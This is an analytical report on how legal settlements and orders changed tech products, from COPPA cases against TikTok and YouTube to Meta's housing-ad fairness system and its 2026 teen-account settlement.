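Musical.ly, an app for sharing lip-sync videos, paid $5.7 million under this law in February 2019. By then the Chinese company ByteDance had bought it and merged it into TikTok. The court order required the company to take down videos that children under 13 had made and to follow the law in future. TikTok responded with a separate American version for under-13s, who could watch selected videos but not post, comment or send messages.

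The 2019 order led to a safer version of the app for children, but a child could avoid it by entering an earlier birth date. In August 2024 the government sued TikTok and ByteDance, alleging that they had broken both COPPA and the 2019 order. According to the complaint, children could skip the age question and reach the main app by signing in through Google or Instagram, and TikTok labelled such accounts "age unknown". Reviewers allegedly spent five to seven seconds on each account they checked for underage use. The government also alleged that TikTok gathered too much data inside the children's version and ignored parents' requests to delete accounts. TikTok disputed the claims and said that many of them concerned practices it had already changed.

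The case against YouTube led to more product changes. In September 2019 its owner, Google, agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York State over claims that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without parental consent. The order required YouTube to let channel owners mark videos as made for children. YouTube went beyond the order in January 2020, when it began turning off personalised advertising, comments and several other features on marked videos.

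Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues measured the settlement's effect in *COPPAcalypse? The YouTube Settlement's Impact on Kids Content* (2023). Across 5,066 leading American channels, they compared changes on children's channels with changes on other channels over the same months, to cancel out anything that affected all of YouTube. The children's channels produced 13% less content than they otherwise would have and shifted towards videos for general audiences. Their views fell by 22%. Production and viewing also became more concentrated among the biggest children's channels, probably because YouTube could no longer match viewers with smaller channels as well.

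This is strong evidence that a privacy settlement changed what users were offered, though the pandemic began two months later and may have affected children's viewing differently from adults'. The study counted videos and views, which show the losses from the change more clearly than its benefit to children's privacy. Video makers, who were not defendants, bore some of those losses.

The new system also depends on accurate labels. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over claims that it had exposed young viewers to targeted advertising by failing to mark some of its YouTube videos as made for children.

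### Chat defaults, cancellation pages and captions

Epic Games' online shooting game Fortnite used to turn on live voice and text chat by default for everyone, including children matched with strangers. The FTC alleged that Epic's own staff had urged the company since 2017 to change the default. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $275 million for breaking COPPA, plus $245 million in refunds over unwanted purchases. The order requires chat to stay off for children and teenagers unless a parent, or the teenager, turns it on.

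Epic had already switched chat off by default for players under 18 that September, while it was under investigation. The order therefore stops Epic from reversing the setting but did not introduce it. Anyone can check compliance by creating a teenager's account.

The FTC's case against Amazon concerned the number of clicks needed to cancel Prime, its paid membership. American customers had to go through four pages, six clicks and 15 options, a process Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic. Under pressure from European consumer authorities, Amazon introduced a two-click process in the European Union in July 2022. It kept the long one for Americans until April 2023, about two months before the FTC sued. Amazon therefore knew how to build a short cancellation process, and introduced it first where regulators were pressing for one.

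Amazon settled in September 2025, days into a trial, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It agreed to put a clear button for declining Prime on its sign-up pages and to let customers cancel as easily as they had joined. Amazon had removed the worst parts of the cancellation process more than two years earlier, so the settlement mainly made that change permanent.

In a private disability-rights case, the National Association of the Deaf sued Netflix because many of its streaming titles had no captions. A Massachusetts federal judge ruled in June 2012 that the Americans with Disabilities Act could apply to a business that exists only online, and Netflix signed a consent decree that October. It agreed to caption every streaming title by the end of September 2014 and to caption new titles faster each year, within seven days by 2016.

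New federal rules also began requiring captions on online programmes that had aired with captions on television. These rules covered only part of the catalogue, so the decree probably led to much of the remaining captioning. Netflix has kept its captions since the decree ended, perhaps because many hearing viewers use them too. The number of captioned titles does not measure the captions' accuracy. In 2018 deaf viewers complained that the captions on *Queer Eye* left out parts of the dialogue.

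### Money without redesign, and redesign without an order

Texas sued Google in 2022 over location tracking, its private browsing mode and its collection of voice and face data. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, less than four days of its parent company's profit at the time. Google did not admit wrongdoing and said the settlement required no new product changes because the claims concerned policies it had already changed. If so, the settlement compensated Texas for past conduct but did not cause the design changes, which Google had made earlier.

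Facebook had been scanning photos to suggest whom users should tag. In 2015, Illinois users brought a class action under a state law that requires companies to get written consent before recording the geometry of someone's face. The law lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a deliberate one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle, after the judge questioned an earlier offer of $550 million. The settlement, like the FTC's 2019 order, let Facebook keep recognising the faces of people who consented.

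In November 2021 Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system, although more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. It promised to delete more than a billion face templates and cited public concern and unclear regulation. Because the shutdown was voluntary, Meta could reverse it. In October 2024 it announced that it would use face recognition again, to catch scam ads that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. The first trials left out Illinois, the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Texas, where Meta had just paid $1.4 billion over the same technology. The lawsuits influenced where Meta was willing to try face recognition but did not end its use.

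Class settlements can also include conduct terms that change nothing. In 2013 an Australian teenager posted a photograph of a Subway "Footlong" sandwich that measured 11 inches, and American customers sued. Subway agreed that for four years it would measure its bread, inspect its restaurants and post a notice that lengths can vary. The customers would get no money, and their lawyers would get about $520,000.

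The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, threw out the Subway settlement in 2017. Subway's dough sticks all weighed the same before baking, so a shorter loaf contained just as much bread. Customers had the same small chance of getting a slightly short sandwich after the settlement as before it. The parties argued that the settlement let a court punish Subway for contempt, but Judge Diane Sykes answered that the power to enforce worthless terms was itself worthless. She called a settlement that pays only the lawyers "no better than a racket". Compliance was easy to check with a ruler, but it would not have changed what customers ate.

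Other courts have accepted similarly weak terms. Users accused Facebook of scanning links in their private messages. Facebook stopped the disputed practices before it settled, and the settlement required it to display a 22-word explanation in its online help pages for one year. The lawyers received almost $3.9 million. In *Campbell v. Facebook* (2020), the Ninth Circuit approved the deal, reasoning that class members had received little but had also given up little, because they could still sue for damages.

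### How the Rytr order ended

Rytr sells an AI writing tool that once included a feature for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature helped people deceive shoppers, citing users who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The commissioners approved the final order on December 16, 2024, with both Republicans dissenting.

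President Trump took office the next month. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the agency cancelled Rytr's order, about a year into what would normally be a 20-year term. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* calls this the agency's first action under the plan. The vote was 2–0. Both votes came from Republicans, the only members then sitting on the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

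The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons for setting aside its order against Rytr. First, the commissioners thought the complaint had never described a violation of the law. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr or that the company knew of such use, and the tool also had honest uses. Second, they reasoned that because the order corrected no violation, it only burdened a young industry.

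The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made much the same legal argument before the White House plan, in a 2024 dissent that compared Rytr to makers of pencils and typewriters. By December 2025 the FTC's majority had changed, but the facts about Rytr were the same as a year earlier. The law lets the FTC reopen an order whenever it decides that the public interest requires it, under a standard no higher than the one for approving the order. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody in the case had a reason to oppose it.

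The commissioners said they would still pursue companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do. They cited the example of an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". That order mainly restricts advertising claims, whereas the Rytr order removed a feature. Under this reasoning, orders that change what an AI tool does are the most vulnerable to cancellation.

The FTC could cancel Rytr's order by itself, whereas a judge would have had to approve the end of a court decree. If Meta wins its argument about the 2019 settlement, the FTC will no longer be able to toughen or cancel Meta's privacy terms without a judge's approval.

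## Settlements that set a measured target for an algorithm

The FTC's orders restricted what Facebook could do with users' data but left the company to decide which users saw each advertisement. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled a Justice Department case over housing ads by agreeing to change how its software distributes them and to meet numerical targets for the result.

### How a neutral ad reached a skewed audience

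An advertiser on Facebook describes an audience, such as adults within 15 miles of Atlanta. Few advertisers have the budget to reach everyone in it, so Meta's software shows the ad to the people it predicts will respond. If men have clicked on similar ads more often than women, the software will show the ad mostly to men, even though the advertiser didn't ask for that.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought ads with neutral targeting and found that they still reached skewed audiences. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, while ads for lumber industry jobs reached one that was 90% male and 72% white. The audiences for housing ads also skewed by race. The advertiser's budget and the ad's content both contributed to the skew.

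In an earlier settlement, reached in March 2019 with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Meta removed housing advertisers' options for targeting people by race, sex and similar traits. It also modified a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. In later tests, the modified tool still produced skewed audiences. Interests and habits can stand in for race or sex, and Meta acknowledged that they could affect who sees an ad even when advertisers don't target by those traits.

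The federal housing department charged Facebook with discrimination that same month, and the Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022, filing the complaint and the settlement together. Meta denied wrongdoing. The *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required it to stop using the customer-resemblance tool for housing ads and to build a system to make the people who saw a housing ad more like the people eligible to see it. Meta also had to keep a searchable library of current housing ads, where people can find ads the software never showed them.

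The penalty in *United States v. Meta Platforms* was $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's summary. Meta took in that much revenue roughly every half minute in 2022, so avoiding the penalty could not have justified the cost of the redesign. Meta agreed to the redesign to end a lawsuit that might have brought years of publicity and a court order with terms it had not agreed to.

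### Adjusting bids while the ad runs

Meta calls its solution the Variance Reduction System. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, gives the company's outline of it, and the settlement and later research fill in the details:

1. The advertiser labels the ad as a housing ad. Meta also looks for housing ads that advertisers have failed to label.
2. Meta identifies the *eligible audience*: everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's services in the past 30 days. It works from a sample of about 6,000 of them.
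3. The ad starts running, and Meta counts its *impressions*. Each showing of the ad to a user is one impression.
4. Meta sorts the impressions by sex, which users state in their profiles, and by race or ethnicity, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the race totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.
5. The system compares the eligible audience with the *actual audience*, the people who have seen the ad.
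6. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the ad's bid for each new user to bring the two closer together. The system then measures again and keeps adjusting until the ad stops running.

The bid matters because each ad space goes to the winner of an instant auction. Meta scores each competing ad by multiplying its bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a score for the ad's quality.

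Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival ad scores 0.20. Meta estimates that Anna has a 2% chance of responding, so the landlord's ad scores 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for her and wins. Ben has a 1% chance, so the ad scores 0.15 for him and loses. If too few people like Ben have seen the ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.6. The score for Ben then rises to 16 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, and he sees the ad.

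The model receives a numerical summary of Ben as a user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not his sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would shrink the gap. Advertisers see neither the bids nor the adjustments.

### The gap as a distance

Mashayekhi et al. (2023), who presented the system to other researchers, wrote that even experts had struggled to say what fairness should mean in advertising auctions. The settlement dealt with this by choosing one measure, the *earth mover's distance*. The name comes from imagining how little earth one would have to move to give one pile the shape of another. Here the earth is impressions, and the piles are the eligible and actual audiences.

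Suppose a housing ad has had 1,000 impressions:

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of actual audience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| White | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| Other | 10% | 12% | +2 |

The differences, ignoring their signs, add up to 28 points. The gap is half of that, 14%, because moving one impression corrects two groups at once. Moving 140 of the 1,000 impressions from white and other users to Black and Hispanic users would make the audiences match, and moving 40 would reduce the gap to 10%.

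Meta weights each eligible person by how many ads they saw in the previous month, so someone who saw 300 counts three times as much as someone who saw 100. A group that uses Facebook less therefore makes up a smaller share of the weighted audience than of the people eligible to see the ad, and the system does not correct for this.

### Targets and results

The 2022 settlement contained no targets at first. It gave the two sides until December to agree on them, and if they failed, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its case. Meta had to report its progress every month in the meantime. The risk of a lapse gave both sides a reason to agree, and the reports let the government see the system's performance before it agreed to the targets. As a result, the targets probably reflected what Meta's engineers expected to achieve.

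The Justice Department (2023) sent the judge the agreed targets in January, after a short extension. For each ad, Meta would calculate one gap for sex and another for race or ethnicity. The targets set the minimum share of ads with gaps of no more than 10%, and the minimum share with gaps of no more than 5%. They rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed level. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share with a sex gap of no more than 10% had to reach 82.6% by the end of April, 87.2% by the end of August and 91.7% by the end of December.

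Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as outside reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department approved the choice. The table gives the percentage of housing ads within each threshold, with the target in brackets. The first figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and the others from its reports of March, June and October 2024.

| Period | Impressions per ad | Sex, gap up to 10% | Sex, gap up to 5% | Race, gap up to 10% | Race, gap up to 5% |
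|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | More than 1,000 | 89.7 (82.6) | 81.6 (73.2) | 77.2 (72.2) | 56.7 (54.3) |
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 300 or more | 87.6 (80.6) | 78.1 (68.5) | 75.6 (69.7) | 52.1 (48.5) |
| Sep–Dec 2023 | More than 1,000 | 94.8 (91.7) | 86.9 (84.5) | 82.3 (81.0) | 63.4 (61.0) |
| Sep–Dec 2023 | 300 or more | 93.8 (90.2) | 83.8 (78.3) | 81.3 (80.1) | 58.8 (56.8) |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | More than 1,000 | 95.5 (91.7) | 87.5 (84.5) | 82.9 (81.0) | 64.3 (61.0) |
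| Jan–Apr 2024 | 300 or more | 94.2 (90.2) | 84.2 (78.3) | 81.4 (80.1) | 59.5 (56.8) |
| May–Aug 2024 | More than 1,000 | 95.1 (91.7) | 89.0 (84.5) | 85.5 (81.0) | 68.8 (61.0) |
| May–Aug 2024 | 300 or more | 93.7 (90.2) | 86.3 (78.3) | 83.8 (80.1) | 64.0 (56.8) |

Guidehouse also confirmed compliance for May to August 2023. Meta met every target in all five periods, though in late 2023 it exceeded one of the race targets by only 1.2 points. The results kept improving in 2024, after the targets had stopped rising. But even under the final targets, almost a fifth of the larger ads could have a race gap of any size.

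Guidehouse recalculated the gaps from totals it received for each ad and matched Meta's figures exactly. That confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. To test the steps that produced the totals, Guidehouse ran made-up users and ads through Meta's process. In one test, the privacy noise cut the share of ads within 5% from 54.2% to 32.9%, making the system look worse than it was. Guidehouse's work also revealed two faults, neither large enough to change the verdict. In late 2023 Meta's software had often drawn smaller samples of the eligible audience than it should have, and in early 2024 Meta had left some ads with more than one label out of the count.

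If Meta had missed its targets, it would have had to explain why and propose a remedy. After two failures in a row, the government could have started a dispute process and eventually gone back to the judge. The judge would have had a number to enforce, unlike in the FTC's order against LabMD, which failed because it was too vague. Negotiators used the same approach in 2026 when they set limits on errors in Meta's age checks.

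### Testing the system with paired ads

Guidehouse checked whether Meta met the targets, but not whether meeting them helped people looking for a home. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect on home seekers, using ads the researchers bought as ordinary customers.

The researchers ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta may reject real housing ads that lack the label, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They drew audiences with equal numbers of Black and white men and women from North Carolina's public voter list, which records race and sex. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. They tested each of the six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

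In all 18 race tests, the system reduced the gap from more than 10% to less than 10%, and in 15 of them to less than 5%. The gap by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

With the system on, an ad also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In one test of the hair product ad, which Meta's software tends to show to Black women, the audience became more balanced, but 268 fewer Black users and 36 fewer white users saw the ad. This *levelling down* happened in four of the six tests of that ad.

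Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This may make the system look somewhat better at closing gaps than it is, because the estimate is based partly on the system's own results. The figures for reach and cost don't depend on this estimate, but they come from small, one-day campaigns for things other than housing, so the loss for a large housing campaign could be bigger or smaller.

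Meta voluntarily extended the system to American job and credit ads in October 2023, without agreeing to any targets for them. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label and with no label. Black users received 43–44% of the impressions when it ran as a housing ad, 55–60% when it ran as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no label. The system therefore changed delivery much less where the settlement set no target. The test used only one ad, but the results were similar for all three audiences.

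### The missing count of people

Imana and colleagues argue that the settlement should have measured *reach*, the number of different people who see an ad, instead of impressions. If a housing ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half of the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split, the gap would be zero, even though 100 times as many men saw the ad.

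The targets also count an ad with a thousand impressions the same as one with a million, so Meta could have met them by applying the system only to small campaigns. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on those. If Meta had exempted the largest 19%, the share that the race target for larger ads allows, the system would have missed 79% of all impressions.

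There is no evidence that Meta did this. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the thresholds more often than the wider group, but 1,000 is too low a cutoff to show much about the biggest campaigns. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for small and large advertisers and barring the system from reducing an ad's total impressions.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the evaluation, adds that the system covers only race and sex, but the government's complaint had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. A housing ad could fail to reach most families with children and still get a perfect score.

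Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler design that divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For each group, this reached more people than Meta's system in most tests, at a lower cost per person, though an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions. Landlords could not run these campaigns themselves, because Meta no longer lets them choose an audience by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. The settlement gave Meta no reason to look for a cheaper design, since advertisers bore the loss of reach and the targets didn't measure it.

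### After June 2026

Court oversight ended on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system is still running. The May 2026 version of Meta's *Special Ad Categories* still barred housing advertisers from choosing an audience by sex or postcode. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, found only trivial edits to Meta's help page on such ads between June 28 and August 1.

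Those rules cover what advertisers may select, and an advertiser would notice if they changed. The Variance Reduction System works inside the auction, so Meta could weaken it or turn it off without any visible sign. Someone could check by repeating the paired test, which would cost $1,440 in advertising for 36 pairs at the same budgets, but nobody seems to have published a repeat since oversight ended.

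Meta has reasons both to keep the system and to drop it. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations expired with the settlement. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal effects alone, which makes a new federal suit less likely. Dropping the system would also make ads cheaper for Meta's customers, if the 2025 results hold for larger campaigns.

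### A banned score and a limit on data

Settlements with SafeRent and RealPage, two companies that sell software to American landlords, limited algorithms without setting a target for the results.

SafeRent scores people who apply to rent a home. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had paid her rent on time for more than 15 years and had a government housing voucher that would cover most of the rent. A property manager still turned her down because of her score. In a class action, she and other renters argued that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers. SafeRent denied this. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. For five years SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside body that the plaintiffs accept has validated the score.

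An auditor can check the ban by ordering a report on a test applicant with a voucher and looking for a score. Checking a validated score would be harder, because someone must first decide what standard it must meet. A score might predict missed rent fairly well and still lead landlords to turn away many voucher holders who would have paid. SafeRent could also obey the ban without helping applicants like Louis. Its reports can still list an applicant's old debts, and a landlord can reject her because of them or buy a score from a competitor.

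RealPage's software recommends rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords, such as the rents their tenants actually paid, to help landlords charge more. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed consent judgment without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only when the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

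The monitor can inspect which data the software reads and how old the training data are, but tenants cannot check either from the rent they pay. RealPage could comply fully while rents stay the same, because the software may still use public prices, including the many rents that landlords advertise. In December 2024 White House economists estimated that pricing algorithms were costing tenants in the affected homes about $70 a month. If most of that cost came from the use of confidential data, the settlement should lower rents, but if the software can keep rents nearly as high using advertised prices, tenants will save little.

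| Settlement | What it limits | What an auditor can check | How the company could comply without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | An output: who sees housing ads | The gap for each ad, if Meta's totals are right | Show ads to fewer people, or repeatedly to the same ones |
| SafeRent | A feature: the score on a report | Whether a score appears | Leave landlords to reject people over the same debts |
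| RealPage | An input: competitors' confidential data | Data sources and the age of training data | Get similar rents from public prices |

A limit on inputs works only if the software cannot substitute other data for what is removed. Facebook's software could, so its ad audiences remained skewed after the 2019 settlement, and three years later the government asked for a limit on outputs. Such a limit would be harder to set for RealPage. Meta's ad audiences could be compared with the people who could have seen the ad, but rents would have to be compared with what landlords would charge if they competed fully, which nobody can observe.

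## The 2026 orders and settlements over Instagram and Facebook

Most Facebook users never noticed the Variance Reduction System, which changed who saw certain advertisements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to more noticeable changes for teenagers, including blocking their access to Instagram and Facebook during certain hours of the night. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and four territories signed the agreement, but Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not.

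### From the March verdicts to the August settlement

Two juries ruled against Meta in the same week of March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay the state $375 million in civil penalties after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. They awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million.

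The Los Angeles award was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but thousands of similar claims were pending. On August 18, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened a bellwether trial in federal court in Oakland over claims that attorneys general had brought in 2023. The trial was expected to last into October, but on August 26 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, including the four from those states.

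James Steyer, the head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credits the settlement to the evidence emerging at trial and a bill pending in California (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said in a panel discussion that she thinks Meta wanted to spare Mark Zuckerberg from testifying (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

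A federal judge entered the consent judgment the same day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. However, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) still described it as awaiting approval.

### The new rules for teenage accounts

EFF (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital-rights group that opposes the settlement and has published many of its clauses. They set these defaults for users aged 13 to 17:

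- Instagram and Facebook close from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging, and send no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- The two apps share a limit of two hours a day. Videos and audio lasting at least 22 minutes don't count towards it.
- The apps pause after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
- Notifications also stop on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year.
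- Teenagers do not see how many likes their posts receive.
- Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery disappear, but filters that add make-up or turn the user into an elf remain.

Meta must also let teenagers switch to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow and turn off autoplay. Recommended posts and autoplay stay on by default.

Several of the settlement's terms restate what Meta already did. Instagram's Teen Accounts have muted notifications overnight since Meta launched them in 2024. EFF notes that Meta has restricted cosmetic effects for teenagers since 2019 and that the settlement's limits on unsuitable content mostly continue existing practice. Instagram brought back a chronological feed in 2022, though users could not make it the default. The night block and the daily limit are much newer, and they are easy to trace to the lawsuit because the settlement sets them out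 hour by hour. The lawsuit may also have influenced Teen Accounts, which Meta launched about a year after most of the states sued.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes the daily limits as ones "teens can't turn off". Parents can turn them off if the teenager links an account to theirs. A parent can then relax the settings without the teenager's permission but needs it to tighten them.

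The two-hour limit will mostly affect heavy users. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported averaging 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, 1.5 on TikTok and 1.9 on YouTube. The average teenager would rarely reach the limit, while one who spends four hours a day on Instagram would lose half of that time or spend it on long videos or another company's app.

### How wrong Meta may be about a user's age

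None of these rules applies to a teenager whom Meta believes to be an adult. The settlement therefore requires Meta, within a year, to apply some form of age assurance to every Instagram and Facebook user in the signing states. Meta must sort users into adults, teenagers and children under 13, and delete the children's accounts.

As in the housing settlement, the negotiators set numerical targets. These are the largest shares of minors whom Meta may wrongly class as adults:

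| Method | Ages 16–17, after one year | Ages 13–15, after one year | Ages 16–17, after two years | Ages 13–15, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from an outside company | 10% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| Developed by Meta | 14% | 7% | 10% | 5% |

If Meta's own method works in the same way as a commercial one, the stricter limits apply. Meta must test its methods every year.

The percentages leave out minors who deliberately fool the system. Suppose 1,000 15-year-olds go through a commercial age check, and 100 get past it by using an older cousin's face. The check wrongly passes 27 of the other 900, or 3%. Meta meets the target even though 127 of the 1,000 have adult accounts. Separate clauses require Meta to limit repeated attempts and watch for behaviour that suggests a user has cheated, but they set no failure rate.

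The settlement also sets no limit on how often Meta may class adults as minors, an error that usually becomes more common as fewer minors are classed as adults. Suppose a tool estimates age from a face, its errors follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of its estimates fall within two years of the true age. To class only 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, Meta would have to treat everyone who looks younger than about 19.6 as a minor. That would wrongly put about seven in ten 18-year-olds in teenage accounts, but fewer than one in 100 people aged 25. Adults wrongly put in teenage accounts could appeal, and Meta must explain its decision.

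Someone who opens a new account and has not gone through an age check after 14 days is generally treated as a teenager. A separate set of protections applies if the user claims to be an adult.

### An auditor with good access and private reports

A committee of up to six attorney general offices will choose an independent auditor jointly with Meta. The auditor can question Meta's staff, inspect its systems and read raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. These terms are stronger than those of Facebook's 2012 privacy order, which let the company pick its own assessor.

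Parents will probably not see the audit results. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently must keep the reports confidential.

It is also unclear what the auditor will measure. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor on Hendrix's panel, read the text as directing the auditor to check whether Meta has introduced the promised features, but not whether compulsive use has fallen. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the auditor and the states will regularly assess both "the implementation and the efficacy" of the features. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, thinks the text allows measures of harm but does not require them. She expected the committee and the auditor to settle this in a work plan written in the first 90 days. She would ask teenagers whether they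 sleep and concentrate better.

A before-and-after comparison would need data from before the limits began. If Meta applies the limits only where the settlement requires them, researchers could also test their effect by comparing teenagers in Texas and Florida, which stayed out of the settlement, with those elsewhere. That comparison would not be possible if Meta extends the limits to the whole country.

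### Stricter terms if TikTok, YouTube and Snap follow

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, but it owes about $5 billion of that only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under "substantively equivalent obligations", including comparable payments. In that case, Meta would also have to lengthen the night block and shorten the daily limit. Bansal and Hendrix describe three ways for the rivals to meet the condition: they can settle on similar terms, a state or federal law can impose those terms, or they can comply voluntarily if someone verifies it.

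Smith & Wesson's 2000 agreement had a similar clause for smart guns. Meta's clause is less vulnerable to rivals' refusal, because the basic limits apply whatever the rivals do. The attorneys general also have a $5 billion incentive to pursue the other companies. Cooper doubted that the rivals would volunteer but thought the money might persuade state legislatures to pass equivalent rules.

On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join. Meta argued that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another", which is plausible given how much time they already spend on other apps. Cooper replied that the argument also shows how strongly these apps hold their users. Meta had little to lose by publishing the letter, because it keeps the $5 billion and the looser limits if the rivals refuse, and it no longer loses teenagers to apps without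 limits if they accept.

Another clause protects Meta from newcomers. If a similar app attracts at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four consecutive months, the condition that all rivals are bound can lapse. Makers of all-terrain vehicles had no such protection when low-cost importers entered their market after 1998. Lawrence worries that the settlement will discourage new social networks, including ones that don't depend on keeping people online.

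Meta also promised that if it agrees to stricter terms with one state, it will extend them to all the states within 30 days. This makes each later concession more burdensome for Meta. New Mexico's order probably doesn't trigger the clause, because a judge imposed it without Meta's agreement.

### New Mexico's order

New Mexico had already won its own order. After the March verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second phase of the trial on the state's public nuisance claim, an old kind of claim against someone who damages something the whole community shares, such as clean air. In August he compared Meta's platforms to factories, with psychological harm to children as their pollution. He ordered the company to change its product and to pay another $567 million towards reducing the harm.

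*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) lists the main changes. Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots and display warnings. It may not recommend children's accounts to adults, and adults may not message children they are not connected to.

| | Settlement with the states | New Mexico's order |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Two hours a day, or about 60 a month | 90 hours a month |
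| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden unless a parent changes the setting |
| Personalised feed | On, with a way to opt out | Unchanged |
| Who checks | An auditor chosen with Meta | The court |
| Length | Ten years | Five years |
| Start | December 2026 for the first features | No deadline |

*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the order lasts five years. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the states' settlement was weaker than his own state's result, but the settlement is stricter on time limits. New Mexico's limit is monthly, so a teenager could use up the 90 hours by spending ten hours a day on Instagram for nine days. New Mexico's order is stronger on contact with adults and on court supervision, but Meta has said it will appeal.

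Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, the main targets of the argument that Instagram is addictive. He reasoned that other platforms use the same features, so restricting Meta alone would harm the company. His order could not bind TikTok, which was not a defendant.

But the same objection applies to the 90-hour limit, which he did impose. One difference is the cost to Meta. A three-hour daily limit affects only unusually heavy users, whereas changes to recommendations would affect every minor in every session. The judge therefore left in place the features whose removal would probably cost Meta the most.

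Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed because she thinks those features play an important part in problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said it's unclear which features do the most harm, and that each will look less harmful when tested alone because they work in combination. A judge who wants strong evidence against a single feature may therefore never get it.

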